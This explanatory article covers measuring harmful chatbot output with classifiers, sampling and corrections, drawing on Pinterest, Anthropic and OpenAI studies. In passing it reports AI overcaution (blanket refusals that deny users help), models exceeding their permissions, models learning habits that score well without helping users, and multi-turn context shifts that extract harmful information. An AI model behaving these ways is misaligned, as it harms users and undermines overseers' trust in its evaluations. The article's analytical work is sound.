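Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a classifier with 80% recall flags 1.2% of replies. The answer then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

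| False-alarm rate | Estimated share of harmful replies | In a million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.51% | about 5,100 |
| 1.0% | 0.25% | about 2,500 |
| 1.2% | 0 | 0 |

A company that measured a false-alarm rate of 1.0% on a few thousand harmless replies couldn't rule out the false-alarm rates in the other two rows. Measuring the rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless replies, and the estimate of harmful output would still range from 0.13% to 0.38%. Recall affects the estimate much less here. With a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, raising recall from 60% to 90% lowers the estimate only from 0.34% to 0.22%.

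Checking the flagged replies takes less work. Suppose reviewers read 400 random flagged replies and find that 68 are harmful, a precision of 17%. Then 1.2% × 17%, or about 0.2%, of all replies are both flagged and harmful, which is a minimum for the true share of harmful replies. Dividing by the recall of 80% gives an estimate of about 0.25%, with a margin of error from 0.20% to 0.31%. This range is narrower than the one from the 38,000 harmless replies. The drawback is that an error in recall, the harder rate to measure, now has its full effect on the estimate. If recall is really 40%, the true share is twice as high.

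### Sampling at Pinterest

A company doesn't need to know the classifier's recall if it also checks unflagged items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. Pinterest measures prevalence as the share of views that go to posts that break a policy, so a post with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as a post with one view.

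To find enough violations, Pinterest's software favours posts that its existing classifiers consider risky. If post $j$ has $C_j$ views and a risk score $s_j$, the chance of drawing it is proportional to

$$C_j\,(s_j + \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that gives even the least suspicious post some chance of selection. The estimate then corrects for the uneven sampling:

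$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of drawing post $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if a separate check finds that the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A post ten times as likely to be sampled gets a tenth of the weight. The risk score affects only which posts get checked, not how they are labeled, so a worse classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

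Reviewers could apply the method to a million chatbot conversations by reading one in ten of the 10,000 riskiest and one in 1,000 of the rest. If they found 60 harmful conversations among the riskiest and one among the rest, the 60 would represent 600 conversations and the one would represent 1,000, for an estimate of 1,600, or 0.16%. If the sample had missed that one conversation, the estimate would have been 0.06%. Pinterest's system checks for estimates that depend heavily on a few heavily weighted items.

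Pinterest uses a language model for most of its checking. The model takes the policy and a post and returns a label with a short reason. The team compares its labels with the majority vote of three people before using it for a new policy, and keeps checking samples afterwards. Dobi and colleagues say this costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone, at comparable quality.

The language model's own false alarms still matter, since a false-alarm rate as high as the true prevalence would nearly double the measured figure. The team therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or 0.01% for a measured prevalence of 0.1%. By the usual rule of thumb, showing that the rate is below 0.01% would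 take around 30,000 harmless posts with no false alarms, so this threshold is hard to apply to the rarest violations.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with anything. A chatbot company would face a bigger privacy problem than Pinterest does, since most conversations have only one intended reader. But the principle applies well to chatbots too. A classifier can help choose which conversations to review, and a more reliable judge can then decide whether they contain harmful output.

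### Why trends mislead

Many companies care less about the level of harm than about whether it is falling. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, a change in the flag rate does point in the right direction:

$$\Delta q = (\text{recall} - \text{FPR}) \times \Delta\pi.$$

If a classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, a rise of 0.10 percentage points in the share of harmful replies raises the flag rate by about 0.08 points. But if the false-alarm rate rises by 0.2 points, the flag rate rises by almost 0.2 points even though the replies are no more harmful.

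Error rates change whenever the company changes the classifier, its threshold or the policy. A chart of Fable 5's biology flags would probably show a sharp drop in August, when Anthropic narrowed the filter, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in users' behaviour.

Flag rates also shift when users or their behavior change. Someone whose request is blocked may reword it five times, producing six flags for one harmful request. A new customer that makes crime-writing software can suddenly raise the violence count. Flags per message, per conversation and per user can therefore follow different trends.

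A company can separate some of these effects by running the old classifier alongside the new one. Suppose the flag rate rises from 1.2% to 1.8% in the week after a classifier update, and the old classifier, at its old threshold, flags 1.3% of that week's conversations. Then about 0.5 percentage points of the rise come from the update and 0.1 from changes in the conversations.

Comparing two chatbots requires holding the users constant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking a fixed set of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having different models continue each one from the same point. OpenAI uses this to look for misbehaviour by the models, such as exceeding their permissions, but the same design works for harmful replies. OpenAI also warns that blocking hides behaviour, because if a classifier stops a request before the model replies, the logs don't show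 what the model would have written. A model that would have given harmful replies can therefore have few in its logs if the classifier blocks the requests that would have led to them.

### The word "you" in comment threads

A classifier that never changes can still create a false trend if its errors are more common in some parts of the data than in others. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) found an example in 1.25 million comments on news sites. Earlier research, mostly using Perspective API, had suggested that discussions become more toxic as they get more replies. Yue compared labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, with the majority vote of each comment's human raters.

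The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply when measured by human votes, but rose by 0.93 points when measured by Haiku's labels. Haiku was reacting to the word "you". It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that people considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups.

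People address each other more often deep in a thread. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain "you" or a similar word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's false alarms therefore became more common with depth, which looked like rising hostility. On a 5% sample, rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment each reply was answering made the problem worse.

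The standard correction also made the problem worse, raising Haiku's trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The formula subtracts the same false-alarm rate at every depth, which doesn't change the slope, then divides by recall minus the false-alarm rate, here about 0.46, which more than doubles it. The correction works only if the error rates are the same at every depth or the analyst measures and corrects for them at each depth separately.

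A model can agree well with people overall and still produce the wrong trend. When Yue had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flag as many as people did, its kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Google's Gemma. But Haiku's labels showed a rising trend, while Gemma's showed a falling one, as the human labels did. In this dataset, even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Yue's solution, like Pinterest's, uses the model's scores to help choose which comments people should label, and uses the human labels to correct the result. About 1,000 human labels were enough to reject Haiku's trend.

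Haiku didn't show the same bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so these numbers don't apply to chatbot logs, but another feature could cause a similar error there. For example, if users write more informally as a conversation goes on, and the classifier is more likely to flag informal language, long conversations will look more harmful than short ones. A company can test for this by measuring false alarms separately for early and late messages.

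### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Published estimates from live traffic have most of these problems. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on disempowerment in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines disempowerment as a user coming to hold less accurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. Since the logs can't show what happened to a user's beliefs, the study measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have such an effect.

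The team filtered out purely technical conversations, had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest from "none" to "severe", and checked the ratings against human labels. In one example, a user fears they have a rare disease because of some general symptoms. If Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the rating for distorted beliefs is "none". If Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats, the rating is "severe". Because the rating depends on the reply as well as the user's message, it is much closer to a measure of harmful responses than a flag on the prompt is.

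| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Chance variation is a minor concern with so many conversations. The rate of 1 in 1,300 represents about 1,150 conversations, enough to estimate it to within about 6% of its value. Classification errors could matter far more. If Claude wrongly gave the severe label for distorted beliefs to only 0.04% of conversations, more than half of the apparent cases would be mistakes. To rule that out, people would have to identify about 7,500 conversations as not severe, and Claude would have to label none of them severe. Missed cases would have the opposite effect, making the measured rate too low. The severe rates are best read as orders of magnitude, and Anthropic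 summarises them this way, as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic also looked for signs that users had acted on what Claude told them, such as a user writing "I regretted it instantly" after sending a message Claude had drafted. It calls these cases "actualized". About 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, and about 0.57% had signs of actualized disempowerment. The smaller figure is a closer measure of harm, but it misses anyone who acts on Claude's advice, for example by ending a relationship, and doesn't return to the conversation to say so.

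User ratings don't fill this gap. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below normal when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or taken actions they regretted, but users who had apparently adopted and acted on false beliefs remained satisfied.

The study found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This result comes only from conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps other consumer conversations for a limited time. Anthropic says it can't tell why the share rose, and one of its suggested explanations involves no change in Claude's influence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 750, and the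 same 20 conversations make up 2.7% of it instead of 2%.

### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

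The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the ratio between them is meaningless.

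These numbers measure users' distress, but people often misread them as a measure of harm by ChatGPT. A suicidal person who gets an excellent reply and calls a helpline still counts towards the 0.15%. The figure would also rise if more people in crisis trusted ChatGPT enough to talk to it, whether or not that trust was good for them.

OpenAI calls the estimates an initial analysis that may change materially. It accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of such conversations, but the post gives no false-alarm rate or recall. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 messages would wrongly count 0.05% of users, a third of the estimated 0.15%. Missed cases could offset or outweigh this overcount.

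OpenAI measured ChatGPT's replies separately, in three ways. The table shows how much less often the updated GPT-5's replies fell short of OpenAI's standards. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's published scores, such as a rise in acceptable replies about self-harm from 77% to 91%.

| Subject | Live traffic | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
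| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5. Both used conversations chosen for their difficulty, so OpenAI warns that error rates on its tests don't represent average traffic. The clinicians' figures still deserve the most weight, because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. The model may therefore have learned some habits that score well under the guides without helping users. Clinicians who judge the replies directly are less likely to reward such habits, though OpenAI recruited them and some also helped write ideal replies.

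The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of replies. If about half of the replies were unacceptable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. This level of agreement is enough to detect a large improvement over hundreds of replies, but experts still disagree on many individual replies. All three methods show an improvement, which is fairly convincing evidence that there was one, but its size is much less certain. OpenAI also says that later measurements may not be comparable because its methods will change.

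### Why a high refusal rate can be a bad sign

Refusals are easy to count, so many safety tests report how often a model refuses harmful prompts. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues for asking whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. These questions also apply to innocent requests that could lead to accidental harm, and the post's example is someone asking for the right dose of a drug. Refusing a parent's question about paracetamol dosage raises the refusal rate but may make an overdose more likely.

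The post's main example is a conversation about suicide. A model that refuses every question on the subject would do very well on a test of refusals but would give no support and direct nobody to human help. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as calling this disengagement a failure in itself. Anthropic also says a flat refusal is rarely right in biology and cybersecurity, where it wants models to help with legitimate work but leave out details that would enable an attack. It recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

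Invented results for two models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, show how the refusal rate can pick the wrong one:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful requests given a safe partial answer | 0 | 38 |
| Harmful requests given a harmful answer | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 30 | 3 |

Model A refuses far more often, but it gives more than twice as many harmful answers and refuses harmless questions from ten times as many people.

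This argument is strong for subjects where a good answer exists. It is weaker for requests such as those for sexual material involving children, where refusing is the only acceptable response and the number of non-refusals is close to the number of harmful replies. Judging whether a reply refuses also takes far less expertise than judging whether it would help someone make a toxin. Refusal rates therefore remain useful as one column in a table like the one above.

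Single-prompt tests can also miss harmful output that appears later in a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how a model can respond properly at first and then give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context. A refusal rate for opening messages is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to later ones. A flag rate has the same limitation if the classifier reads messages one at a time.

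### Flags as an alarm

Flag rates are much better at revealing sudden changes than at measuring the amount of harmful output. Errors that stay the same from one day to the next affect both days equally, so an operator can detect a change without knowing the true amount of harm. Tracking the rate also takes almost no extra resources if the classifier is already running.

Suppose a company has a million conversations a day and normally flags 1.2% of them, or 12,000. If conversations are independent, chance typically moves that count by about 110 either way. An increase of 600 would be more than five times that, and the company could notice it the same day. Real traffic varies more than this because of weekends and school holidays, so comparing a Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays is safer.

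A total count can still hide a serious change in a rare kind of harm. If conversations involving that harm triple from 100 to 300 a day, a classifier with 80% recall produces 160 more flags, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a daily total of 12,000. If the harm's own category normally gets 300 flags a day, its typical variation is only about 17, and the extra 160 are unmistakable. Separate alarms for each category, product and customer are more sensitive, but a company that runs hundreds of them will get more false alarms by chance.

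An alarm should prompt a check of the labels, as it does at Pinterest. Pinterest's system alerts the person on duty when prevalence moves by more than a set amount in a week. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect at first, because labelling errors tend to push the measured rate of a rare violation upwards. The system labels the same posts again, and experts examine those that affect the estimate most. If the labelling was at fault, the team corrects the figures for the affected days. OpenAI similarly tracks flags for misaligned behaviour from one step of reinforcement learning to the next, and may change or pause the training in response.

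An alarm of this kind can't detect harm that the classifier doesn't recognise, or harm that grows too slowly to stand out from week to week. It is also useless if nobody investigates it. Unusually low counts should also trigger an alarm, because zero flags can mean that no classifier is running, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms.
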